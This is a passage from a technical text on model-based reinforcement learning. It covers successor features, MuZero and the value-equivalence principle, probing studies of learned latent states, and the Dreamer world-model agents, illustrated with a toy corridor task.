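Successor features separate an agent's knowledge from its goals more cleanly than an ordinary value function does. An agent can reverse its goals by changing the sign of $w$ while keeping $\psi$. But the agent can only be given goals that are weighted sums of its features, and someone has to choose those features before the agent learns anything about the goals.

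This can fail when the features are computed from the corridor's observations. The observations never show the load, so any choice of weights assigns a step the same reward with and without it. Suppose the agent fits its weights to data from random movement, in which one in eight steps taken from either end earns a reward. It then learns a reward of ⅛ for each step taken from an end and zero for every other step. The best policy for that learned reward is to walk to the nearer end and push against the wall forever. Once there, the agent expects about 2.5 in discounted reward but collects at most one reward.

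The 2018 follow-up to Barreto and colleagues showed that a guarantee can still hold for a reward outside the span of the features if some reward within the span is close to it. If the two rewards never differ by more than $\delta$, a policy that is optimal for the one within the span loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in return on the other. In the corridor, the closest reward within the span of the observations differs from the true reward by ½ at the ends, so the bound on the loss is 20. The best policy there earns only 5.39, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

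Adding a feature that is 1 on steps where the load flag changes fixes the problem. Only pickups and deliveries change the flag, and each gives a reward of 1, so this one feature with a weight of 1 expresses the task exactly. Adding the flag itself as a feature would not work, because having a load would have to lower the reward by 1 at the loading end and raise it by 1 at the unloading end, and a single weight cannot do both. As with the general value function for reward, the agent's state must also track the flag.

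With the forward-backward method, the designer doesn't have to choose the features but still has to choose the state. If the state is the current observation, $B$ has the same value with and without a load, and the agent pushes against the wall as before. An agent with a memory can learn features from past rewards that represent the flag, because the rewards depend on it, but then its earlier tasks determine which later tasks it can handle.

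The lamp is a less obvious case because the published task never requires it. With the lamp as a feature, the agent could be rewarded for the light being on, but its actions would not affect how often it was on. Suppose a later task rewards only deliveries made while the lamp is on. The agent can meet this condition by waiting a step at the wall, but only if its state and features include the lamp.

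## MuZero and the value-equivalence principle

With successor features, the agent can pursue a new reward only if its features already cover it, so the designer has to guess what may matter. DeepMind's MuZero learns a world model from one reward, without a list of features. That reward determines what information the model has to keep.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019; published in *Nature* in 2020) presented MuZero as the successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi by searching ahead with the rules of each game, which determine where a move leads, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model, so it can also play video games without being given their rules.

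### Three functions and a search

The model has three parts, all neural networks. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state $z^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a hypothetical action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each action, and a value:

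$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (\hat r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\hat p^k, \hat v^k) = f(z^k).$$

For Atari games, the input to $h$ is the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them. For chess, it is the last 100 positions, since whether a game is drawn can depend on earlier positions. To look five moves ahead, MuZero then applies $g$ five times, each time to the latest latent state, without receiving another observation.

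It chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures one branch at a time. The nodes of the tree are latent states, with $z^0$ at the root. Each simulation starts at the root and at every node takes the action with the highest score

$$Q(z,a) + c\,P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking the action, $P$ is the probability $f$ assigned to the action, $N$ is the number of times simulations have taken it, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits to the node. The second term is large for actions with a high $P$ that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation takes an action not yet tried at its node, MuZero applies $g$ and $f$ once each, adds the resulting latent state to the tree, and uses the predicted rewards and value to update $Q$ and $N$ along the path.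 After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari games, it picks a move according to how often the simulations took each action at the root.

MuZero receives the list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search could in principle consider an illegal move or continue past the end of a game. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the network soon stops proposing moves that never occur in its training games, and they trained it to treat a finished game as a state that repeats forever.

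### Three losses

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, computes $z^0$ at its start, and applies $g$ to the actions that the agent actually took over the next $K = 5$ steps. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the loss

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r(r_{t+k-1}, \hat r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^v(\hat G_{t+k}, \hat v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p^k)\Big] + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

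The first term compares each predicted reward with the reward the agent received. The second compares each predicted value with a target $\hat G$, which is the final result in board games and, in Atari games, the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the return after them. The third compares the predicted policy with $\pi$, the share of visits the search gave to each action, so $f$ learns to predict without searching what the search found only after many simulations. The last term is a mild penalty on large network weights $\theta$.

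MuZero's loss has no term that compares a latent state with an observation. Models trained to reconstruct observations, such as Dreamer, have such a term, but MuZero uses observations only as input to $h$. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". By Sutton's standard, the agent can verify its predicted rewards, and over time its values, but it has nothing to compare the latent state $z^3$ with.

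### Results and successors

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero in Go, with a smaller network, and matched it in chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 percent for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which had no model. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, compared with R2D2's 37.5 billion. MuZero Reanalyze, a version that runs new searches on stored games to get better training targets, reached 731 percent with 200 million frames, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier agent.

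Search mattered more in Go than in Atari. The Go program kept improving as its thinking time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move, although it was trained with only 0.1. In Atari the gains stopped at about 100 simulations, and the program played well with just one, which amounts to following the policy that $f$ outputs. Search was still important during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's losses with ordinary Q-learning on Ms. Pacman, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

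Later versions of MuZero removed several of the original's limits. Murphy describes Sampled MuZero, which handles large or continuous sets of actions, and MuZero Unplugged, which learns from recorded play without acting. EfficientZero adds a loss for predicting the next latent state, so the model learns from every transition and not only from rewards and values. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) cite work in which an improved search played Go well with only two or four simulations per move, and they list video compression among the practical uses of this family of methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers Stochastic MuZero, which handles environments with random outcomes. *TransZero* (2025) uses transformers to expand many parts of the search tree in parallel.

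### Value equivalence

MuZero's model can be wrong about almost everything and still be good for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. Their definition uses the Bellman update for a fixed policy $\pi$, which takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state and returns another:

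$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big].$$

A model consists of a reward function $r$ and transition probabilities $p$, so each model has its own updates. To compare two models, the designer chooses some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions, $\mathcal{V}$. The models are value equivalent for that choice if their updates always agree:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

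In the chain from the previous section, A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to itself. C pays 1 per step, $\gamma$ is ½, and the values of A, B and C are ½, 1 and 2. Suppose a false model instead moves from A to C with probability ⅓ and back to A with probability ⅔. Updating A with the true value function $v$ gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$ in the real chain and $\tfrac12\big(\tfrac13 \cdot 2 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12\big) = \tfrac12$ in the false model. The two are therefore value equivalent for $v$, even though the false model never moves from A to B. They are not value equivalent for a second function, equal to 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, because the update for A is then ½ in the real chain and 0 in the false model.

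Adding policies or functions can therefore only shrink the class of acceptable models. Grimm and colleagues proved that once the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model remains, or none if the designer's family of models does not include it. They also showed that adding a weighted sum of functions already in the set does not change the class, so a finite number of functions is enough.

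In the corridor without the lamp, for instance, there are ten states and two actions. If the rewards are known, a model still has 180 free probabilities, nine for each of the 20 state-action pairs. Checking one function under "always left" and "always right" gives 20 equations, so nine well-chosen functions give 180, which only the true dynamics satisfy.

A designer usually wants to stop well before that point, because a network of limited size can't represent everything. The usual way to fit a model, maximum likelihood, makes the observed transitions as probable as possible and uses capacity on all of them alike. Grimm and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the model family contains one. They also compared maximum likelihood with value-equivalent learning on small tasks, including navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart,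 with limits on model complexity. Planning with the value-equivalent models gave better policies, especially under the tightest limits.

### Proper value equivalence

The designer must still choose the functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes that choice by requiring the model and the environment to agree after many successive updates rather than one. Repeated updates under a policy converge to that policy's value function from any starting function, so in the limit only the choice of policies matters. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment, $\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi$.

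The false model of the chain passes this test. The chain offers no choices, so there is only one policy, and the false model gives it the correct values of ½, 1 and 2. So even when the set contains all policies, the class can include many models besides the true one. In a four-room grid, Grimm and colleagues drew such a model at random and found that it allowed diagonal moves that the real grid forbids. Its errors balance out, so it still gives every policy the right value.

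All of these models are good enough for planning. If a model gives every deterministic policy its true value, it ranks the policies correctly, so the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. The guarantee fails if the value match excludes even one policy, since that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it.

MuZero's training falls far short of this condition. Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified version of its loss, with squared errors and no policy term. Under a smoothness assumption about the value errors, they showed that this loss is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the squared proper-value-equivalence error for the policy that collected the data. The corridor has 1,024 deterministic policies, and over a million with the lamp. A low loss means the model is about right for one of them, but the search uses the model to look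 for better ones. He and colleagues found that trained models become less accurate for policies further from the one that gathered their data.

Grimm and colleagues used the theory to modify MuZero. They stored past policies with their value functions and added a loss that trains the model to be accurate for those policies too. The change raised the median score on the 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount over 500 million frames.

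### When the model is random

The original MuZero has a deterministic dynamics function, so a given latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state. Many environments are random, so a designer may want a stochastic model, which samples the next state from a distribution. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that MuZero's loss is uncalibrated for such models, meaning that minimizing it can lead to the wrong model even with unlimited data.

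Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and never to a third state worth 4. The training loss is the squared difference between the value of the state the model samples and the value of the state the agent reached. The true model samples independently of what happened, so half the time it picks the other state and has a squared error of 100, which makes its average loss 50. A model that always predicts the state worth 4 has an average loss of $\tfrac12(16 + 36) = 26$. The false model therefore has a lower loss, even though it puts the expected value at 4 instead of 5.

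The reason is visible when one splits the average error into parts, with $\hat s$ for the model's draw and $s'$ for the real next state:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v(\hat s) - v(s'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}\,v(\hat s) - \mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,v(\hat s) + \mathrm{Var}\,v(s').$$

Only the first part measures whether the model has the right expected value. The last part is the randomness of the world, which no model can change. The middle part penalizes the model for its randomness, so training pushes it to be too certain. Voelcker and colleagues propose estimating the middle part from several next states drawn from the model, which requires no extra experience, and subtracting it. In the example, the true model then has an error of 25 and the false one still has 26.

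The correction doesn't fix the value function, which MuZero trains with the same loss. When the model samples the state worth 10 but the agent reached the one worth 0, the loss pulls the estimated value of the first state toward 0. Over time the estimates for both states drift toward 5, even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value function separately, with ordinary temporal-difference learning.

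A deterministic model avoids the problem because its middle part is zero. Under some continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can provably give the right expected value one step ahead in a random environment. In the example, it would need a latent state with value 5, which corresponds to no possible outcome.

The practical effect of this varies. On small random test problems, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error, except where the environment was almost deterministic. The correction clearly improved results with the MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid tasks but made less difference on simulated dog tasks. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no randomness, but a deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks.

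### MuZero in the corridor

The earlier sections traced two histories to cell 1, one with a load (L1) and one without (U1). When the recorded agent then went left twice, its second step earned 1 from U1 and 0 from L1. If $h$ gave both histories the same latent state, $g$ would have to predict the same reward for both. An agent that moves at random is unloaded on a quarter of its visits to cell 1, so the best single prediction is ¼, which leaves an average squared error of 3/16. Only a latent state that includes the load flag can bring the error to zero. The value and policy losses also favor including the flag, since U1 and L1 differ in value and need opposite moves.

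From any cell, the right actions reveal the difference within three steps, so the reward loss alone is enough with five unrolled steps. A much longer corridor would require the value loss, because value targets reach further ahead. No loss can recover information missing from the input, so with an input of 32 observations, as in Atari, an agent that has stayed in the middle cells for longer than that may have no record of its last visit to an end.

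Since the lamp never matters in the published task, a latent state that omits it can reach the same loss as one that includes it. Only the mild penalty on large weights discourages the network from representing the lamp, so a trained network might still do so by accident.

Grimm and colleagues proved that a proper value-equivalent model may give a variable any dynamics if no policy in the set has a value that depends on that variable. The lamp meets this condition only if every policy in the set ignores it. The value of "left when the lamp is on, right when it is off" depends on the lamp, so a model that is right about every policy has to get the lamp right too. But the agent loses nothing by leaving such policies out, because some optimal policy ignores the lamp.

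In the task from the end of the previous section, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each delivery made while the lamp is on and nothing for other deliveries. A round trip takes eight steps and the lamp's cycle repeats every two, so an agent that walks back and forth without pausing makes every delivery with the lamp in the same state. Either all of its deliveries are rewarded or none are. If none are, waiting one extra step at the left wall, once, corrects the timing. From U0, the optimal value is about 2.42 if the timing is already right and 2.30 if the agent has to wait first.

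Suppose the agent keeps its old latent states, which do not encode the lamp, and learns only new reward and value outputs from them. Half of the deliveries in its data earned a reward, so it predicts ½ for every delivery. Waiting at the wall then seems only to delay the reward, so the search never chooses it. The agent expects 1.21 from U0 but gets either 2.42 or nothing, depending on when it started. More simulations would not help, because no state in the search tree encodes the lamp.

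The agent can recover by retraining the whole model on the new reward. The lamp is still in its observations, and the reward loss now requires $h$ to encode the lamp's state and $g$ to flip that state at every step. But the agent must first collect rewards under the new task, even though it saw the lamp alternate throughout the old one.

### Economical, or tied to one reward

Leaving the lamp out of the model can be seen as good design, since most of what a camera records is similarly irrelevant to the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that a model has much less to maintain if it need not reproduce its observations, and earlier models that predicted whole screens had lagged behind model-free agents on Atari. The experiments with limited models support this view, at least for small tasks.

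The other reading is that MuZero has learned one task very well and little else. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) calls what it learns a "partial world model". The false model of the chain shows how partial such a model can be. Its values are correct as long as the reward is at C. If the reward moves to B and is now 4, the true value of A is 2, but the false model gives 0 because it contains no path from A to B. The successor representation got this case right without any new experience of the chain.

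Both readings describe the same property, and the choice between them depends on how well the designer knows the rewards the agent will face. The definition of winning in Go is fixed, but a household robot will get requests that nobody thought of during training. Value equivalence also allows intermediate cases. Training on several rewards adds value functions to the set and rules out more models, so a model that also had to be accurate for the lamp task would have to represent the lamp.

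In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence on how MuZero copes with new rewards. They first tested it on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. On unseen levels, MuZero trained on 30 million frames beat the best earlier methods trained on 200 million. Extra losses that make the latent state predict or reconstruct more of what the agent observes improved it further. Planning and the extra losses helped less on Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm trains on 45 tasks and then has to learn others with different rewards.

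That fits the second interpretation but is only weak evidence for it. If missing information were the whole problem, the extra losses should have helped most on the new rewards, because they train the latent state to keep information that the old rewards did not require. New tasks for a robot arm also require movements it has never practised, which a richer latent state does not provide.

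## What trained MuZero models turned out to contain

MuZero's training requires only that its latent states predict the right rewards, values and policies, so researchers have to examine a trained agent to learn what else those states contain. They have compared the model's predictions with a simulator's output, plotted its latent states, and trained extra networks to decode observations or hidden facts from them.

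### Predicted and actual rewards

He and colleagues asked whether training a model to be value equivalent, meaning that its values match the environment's, makes it so. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, though their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. In the versions they used, all three environments are deterministic and fully observable. This favours MuZero, because its losses can lead to wrong values in random environments, as *λ-models* (2023) also shows.

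Their test starts from a state that the agent visits and takes a sequence of $h$ actions, both in the true simulator and in the learned model. The value error is the difference between the two discounted sums of rewards:

$$\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\big(r_{t+k-1}-\hat r^{\,k}\big)\Big|$$

The test evaluates a policy by averaging the difference over the sequences that the policy would choose. It does not use the value network, so it isolates the learned dynamics.

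For the agent's own policy, which had collected the training data, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with each further step, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training.

The error was larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. He et al. measured this by trying every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. One would expect this result in the corridor, for example, because a trained agent walks from end to end and almost never turns around in the middle, so its data contain few examples of what happens when it does.

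Models saved early in training made large errors when used to evaluate the same agent's later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Planning is unlikely to find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value. The effect on accuracy was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the policies' rewards hardly differ over five steps.

### Planning without the policy prior

MuZero's search favours actions with a high policy prior, which is the probability the prediction function $f$ gives to each action. He et al. replaced this prior with a uniform one, which treats all actions alike. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the outcome depended on the learned dynamics.

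| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, uniform prior | works partly, far worse than with the true simulator | fails | fails |
| Learned model, learned prior, compared with following the prior without search | better, given enough simulations | better, given enough simulations | no better |

Extra simulations soon reduced the disadvantage of a uniform prior when the search used the true simulator, but did so much more slowly, if at all, when it used the learned model. The learned prior must therefore do more than speed up the search. In Cart Pole, the value error along the paths that the search explored was lower with the learned prior. Training makes this prior imitate the agent's past behaviour, so it steers the search toward actions for which the model has had the most data.

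He et al. conclude that a model trained for value equivalence need not end up value equivalent. They suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it find better policies through search.

The evidence for the first claim is strong for these agents, but they were small. The latent states had 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander, and the Breakout agents used a setup meant for learning from limited data. Random play is also a harder test of the model than MuZero's normal search, which stops after a few steps and uses the value network's estimate.

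In other agents, inaccurate dynamics may not be the main obstacle to planning. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that planning performance did not correlate with the model's error, over either one step or longer rollouts. The suspected cause of poor planning was the value function, which had learned the value of a policy network although the planner behaved differently. MuZero is less exposed to this mismatch because its value targets come from the search.

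### Encoded and imagined states

A MuZero agent can reach a latent state by encoding observations with $h$ or by predicting the result of an action with $g$. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) compared the two on Cart Pole and on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They used latent states of only four or eight numbers, projected them onto three dimensions and plotted them.

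In Mountain Car, the encoded states largely preserved the layout of the car's possible positions and velocities, as expected, since $h$ receives both as input. But the trained network had stretched and folded this layout, moving states far apart when they had almost the same position and velocity but very different values. The values of such states differ because the car cannot get directly from one to the other.

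The researchers then traced a successful run through the latent space in two ways. They encoded every observation with $h$, and they also encoded only the first one and applied $g$ for the remaining steps. The two paths should have coincided, but across experiments they repeatedly went through completely different regions.

MuZero's loss allows the same situation to have different latent states. Suppose the agent in the corridor carries a load from cell 0 to cell 1. The latent state that $h$ computes on arrival can differ from the one that $g$ predicted beforehand, because the loss requires only that $f$ give the right outputs for both. The network may therefore have to learn the value of that situation twice.

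De Vries and colleagues tried two extra losses to bring the paths together. Their contrastive loss penalizes the squared distance between the imagined state and the encoding of the observation that followed. It only adjusts $g$ to match $h$, because otherwise the network could minimize the loss by making all states alike. Their other loss trains a decoder on the imagined states.

Neither loss helped in Cart Pole. MuZero solved it about 75 percent of the time, while an agent with the true model solved it consistently. In Mountain Car, both losses sped up learning, especially the contrastive loss, but all versions ended up performing equally well. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the extra losses help most when rewards are rare and so provide little to learn from.

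In another Mountain Car test, the agents received a real observation only every so many steps. All versions, including plain MuZero, solved the task with one observation every ten steps, although they had trained on sequences of only three. So imagined states can be good enough to act on even when they are far from the encoded ones. Only an agent with the contrastive loss and a four-number state succeeded with 200 steps between observations, and this result comes from a single run.

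### Decoding boards and screens

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) inspected larger agents by training MuZero with a decoder on 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15x15 board), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. For the Atari games, they added a loss that, like the contrastive one, aligns imagined and encoded states. They compared the decoded images with the real boards and screens.

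Immediately after $h$ encoded the observation, the decoded stones in Go and Gomoku were accurate. The decoded Atari screens had the right outlines, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurry in Ms. Pacman. Accuracy fell as $g$ predicted further ahead. The boards stayed clear for a few steps and were blurry after 20, while the Atari screens deteriorated sooner, especially beyond the five steps used in training. Positions from early in training, which the finished agent rarely reaches, decoded worse in all five games.

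The latent state may well encode the ball even though the decoded image omits it. A ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely increases the decoder's loss, and the agent could hardly play well without any record of the ball.

A decoder that trains together with the agent also changes what it is meant to measure, because its loss pushes $h$ and $g$ to keep whatever the image requires. In the corridor, it would put the lamp into the latent state. Guei and colleagues found that agents trained with a decoder were 89 Elo points stronger in Go and 49 in Gomoku than agents trained without one. The agents with a decoder scored 4,529 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 3,733 without it, and 359 in Breakout, compared with 383. Scores in Pong were about the same. They concluded that the decoder did not significantly affect play overall.

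Agents that play equally well can have very different latent states, since many models are value equivalent. In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, but the scores showed no clear trend. The clear images therefore show what MuZero's latent states can contain when the training loss encourages it, and plain MuZero may keep less.

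Decoding does not have to interfere with training. *LeWorldModel* (2026) shows recognizable scenes decoded from a model trained without a reconstruction loss. However, that model is trained to predict its own next latent state, which favors keeping the details of a scene more than MuZero's training does.

### How search makes up for errors

Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of a search tree in Gomoku. Some nodes held impossible positions, with a stone on an occupied point or play continuing after one side had won. These decoded into blurry boards, but the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so the search could reach such positions without much harm.

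Averaging also helps, because the search rates an action by the mean of the values it finds further down the tree. If one value is 0.3 too high and another 0.2 too low, their mean is only 0.05 too high. In Go, the mean over 15 or 30 imagined steps had a much lower error than a single value. In Gomoku the errors levelled off, and in Pong averaging made no difference but the errors stayed bounded.

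This explanation requires the errors to vary in direction, since averaging cannot remove a consistent bias. Guei and colleagues measured the errors along games the agent had played, and treated $f$'s value for the encoded state as correct. Jinke He and colleagues found the largest errors on action sequences the agent rarely chooses, which Guei and colleagues' measurement doesn't cover.

The playing results suggest that search compensates for the learned model's errors only up to a point. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations, probably because the model's errors accumulated.

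### Probing for hidden cards

A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact from an agent's latent states. Researchers freeze the agent first so that training the probe doesn't change it. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the latent state's values, shows whether the state encodes the fact linearly, while a small neural network can also detect nonlinear encodings. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

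*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) applied linear probes to a MuZero agent for Skyjo, a card game in which players try to finish with a low total and many cards lie face down. The probes used 44,179 decisions from 150 games. They recovered the number of face-down cards with an $R^2$ of 0.75 and the sum of the visible cards with an $R^2$ of 0.48, but the $R^2$ for the sum of the face-down cards was not above zero.

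Haile concludes that the agent discards hidden information, but the result may instead reflect a problem with the probes. The average Skyjo card is worth about 5, so the number of face-down cards gives a rough estimate of their sum. A probe that can recover the number should therefore score above zero on the sum. Its failure to do so may mean that the probes did not generalize well from one game to another.

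Haile also trained a version that predicts each player's chance of winning and final rank, and that takes as input the identity of the player it is evaluating. Its probe scores for hidden cards were positive but low, at 0.08 for the player's own cards and 0.17 for the opponent's. It won 75 percent of 1,000 games against the plain agent. This version had both better play and better probe scores, but that does not show that one caused the other.

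### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that the latent state contains the information, but the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. If a latent state in the corridor were just a copy of the last 32 observations and actions, a powerful probe could work out from it whether the agent has a load, even though the agent had never done so. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of language models, controls for this by training a second predictor directly on the observations. It counts a variable as computed by the model only if the probe predicts it better than the second predictor does.

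A successful probe also does not show that planning uses the information. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a model on an object-pushing task. Their probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$, but their success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. The planner chose actions by the distance between the imagined latent state and the goal's latent state, and in some versions this distance poorly reflected real progress. MuZero doesn't plan by distance, so it avoids this failure, but its search could also fail to use information that a probe finds.

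Probes of encoded states also cannot detect faults in the dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner the true simulator of a cart and pole, with noise added to the simulator's transitions. The probes still scored a perfect 1 while the planner's reward fell.

They also tested TD-MPC2, a planning agent that learns from reward and value, like MuZero, but is also trained to predict its next latent state. They scored how closely its imagined states matched the encoded ones after ten steps, with 100 for a perfect match. The score was 97 when the agent received the physical state and 30 when it received camera images. Giving the image-based agent the true velocities raised the score to 81 but barely changed its reward. An agent can evidently control a cart and pole well with a poor model, perhaps because its policy and value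 networks compensate for the model's errors.

For value-trained models, what to probe for also matters. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that states made for prediction and states made for decisions need different probes. If a probe doesn't find the lamp in MuZero's latent state, the model isn't at fault, but a missing load flag would be a serious fault.

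Testing whether planning uses the flag requires an intervention. One could take the latent state of an agent with a load in cell 1, alter it until the probe detects no load, and run the search again. If the agent now heads left to the pile instead of right, its planning depends on what the probe measured. The same experiment with the lamp should not change the agent's direction.

Haile did a cruder version of this by removing the player-identity input from the trained agent. The intact agent won 81 percent of 1,000 games against the altered one. This shows that the agent relies on the input, but not that the agent uses it to reason about hidden cards. The altered network may also play badly because it was not trained on such inputs, and editing a latent state in the corridor could cause the same problem.

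## Dreamer and models trained to reconstruct observations

Guei and colleagues added a decoder to MuZero mainly to examine the learned model, and the agents played about as well without one. In Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, the decoder supplies most of the training signal. Dreamer's reconstruction loss penalises the model when it cannot reproduce the observation from its latent state, so the state has to contain whatever is in the observation, whether or not it affects reward.

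### Training inside a dream

The approach goes back to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which trained three networks one after another. The vision network compresses each image into a short code and learns by reconstructing the image from that code. The recurrent memory network predicts a probability distribution over the next code from the current code, the action and its own hidden state. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), explains that it predicts a distribution because many environments are random. The controller is a tiny network that chooses actions from the code and the memory network's hidden state.

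According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller was the first to pass the usual threshold for solving a car-racing benchmark. On a task based on the game Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, and it then worked in the real game without further training. They also noticed that an agent trained this way can learn behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong, since it "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network" (quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

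In the corridor, nothing in this design trains the vision or memory network to keep the load flag. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out that the vision network has no access to the memory, so it gives "travel" the same code with and without a load. The memory network could keep track of the load, but its loss measures only how well it predicts the next code, which the load never affects. Reward is used only to train the controller, after the other two networks are fixed.

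### Memory, guess and correction

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) presented PlaNet, an agent that plans in latent space at every step. It introduced the recurrent state-space model, which Dreamer took over. The model's state has a deterministic part $m_t$ and a random part $z_t$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes $m_t$ as carrying memory and $z_t$ as capturing uncertainty. If the whole state were sampled afresh at every step, a fact such as the load could get lost. If none of it were random, the model could predict only one future.

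Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. At each step, its model computes

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & m_t = f(m_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{guess:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid m_t)\\
\text{correction:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid m_t, o_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid m_t, z_t)\\
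\text{reward model:}\quad & \hat r_{t-1} \sim p(\hat r_{t-1} \mid m_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The model first updates its memory with the last action and predicts a distribution for $z_t$ from the memory alone. When the observation $o_t$ arrives, the encoder $q$ computes a corrected distribution, and the model samples $z_t$ from it. The decoder then reconstructs the observation from the memory and the sample, and the reward model predicts the reward for the step just taken. Another output, $\hat c_t$, predicts whether the episode continues.

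Suppose the agent in the corridor, without the lamp, starts in a random cell and steps left. Two of the five cells lead to "loading" and three to "travel", so a well-trained model's guess gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent then observes "loading", the correction moves all the probability to that outcome. When the agent next steps right, the guess already gives "travel" a probability of 1 and needs no correction.

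### The loss

All the parts of the model train together on stretches of recorded experience. Writing $q_t$ for the corrected distribution and $p_t$ for the guess, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(o_t \mid m_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_{t-1} \mid m_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid m_t, z_t) + \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\bar q_t \,\Vert\, p_t]\big) + 0.1 \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q_t \,\Vert\, \bar p_t]\big) \Big].$$

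The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the next two penalise wrong predictions of the reward and of the end of the episode. The last two contain the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q \Vert p] = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$, which measures how much the observation changed the guess. It is zero if the two distributions are equal. In the example above, the divergence is $\ln \frac{1}{0.4} \approx 0.92$.

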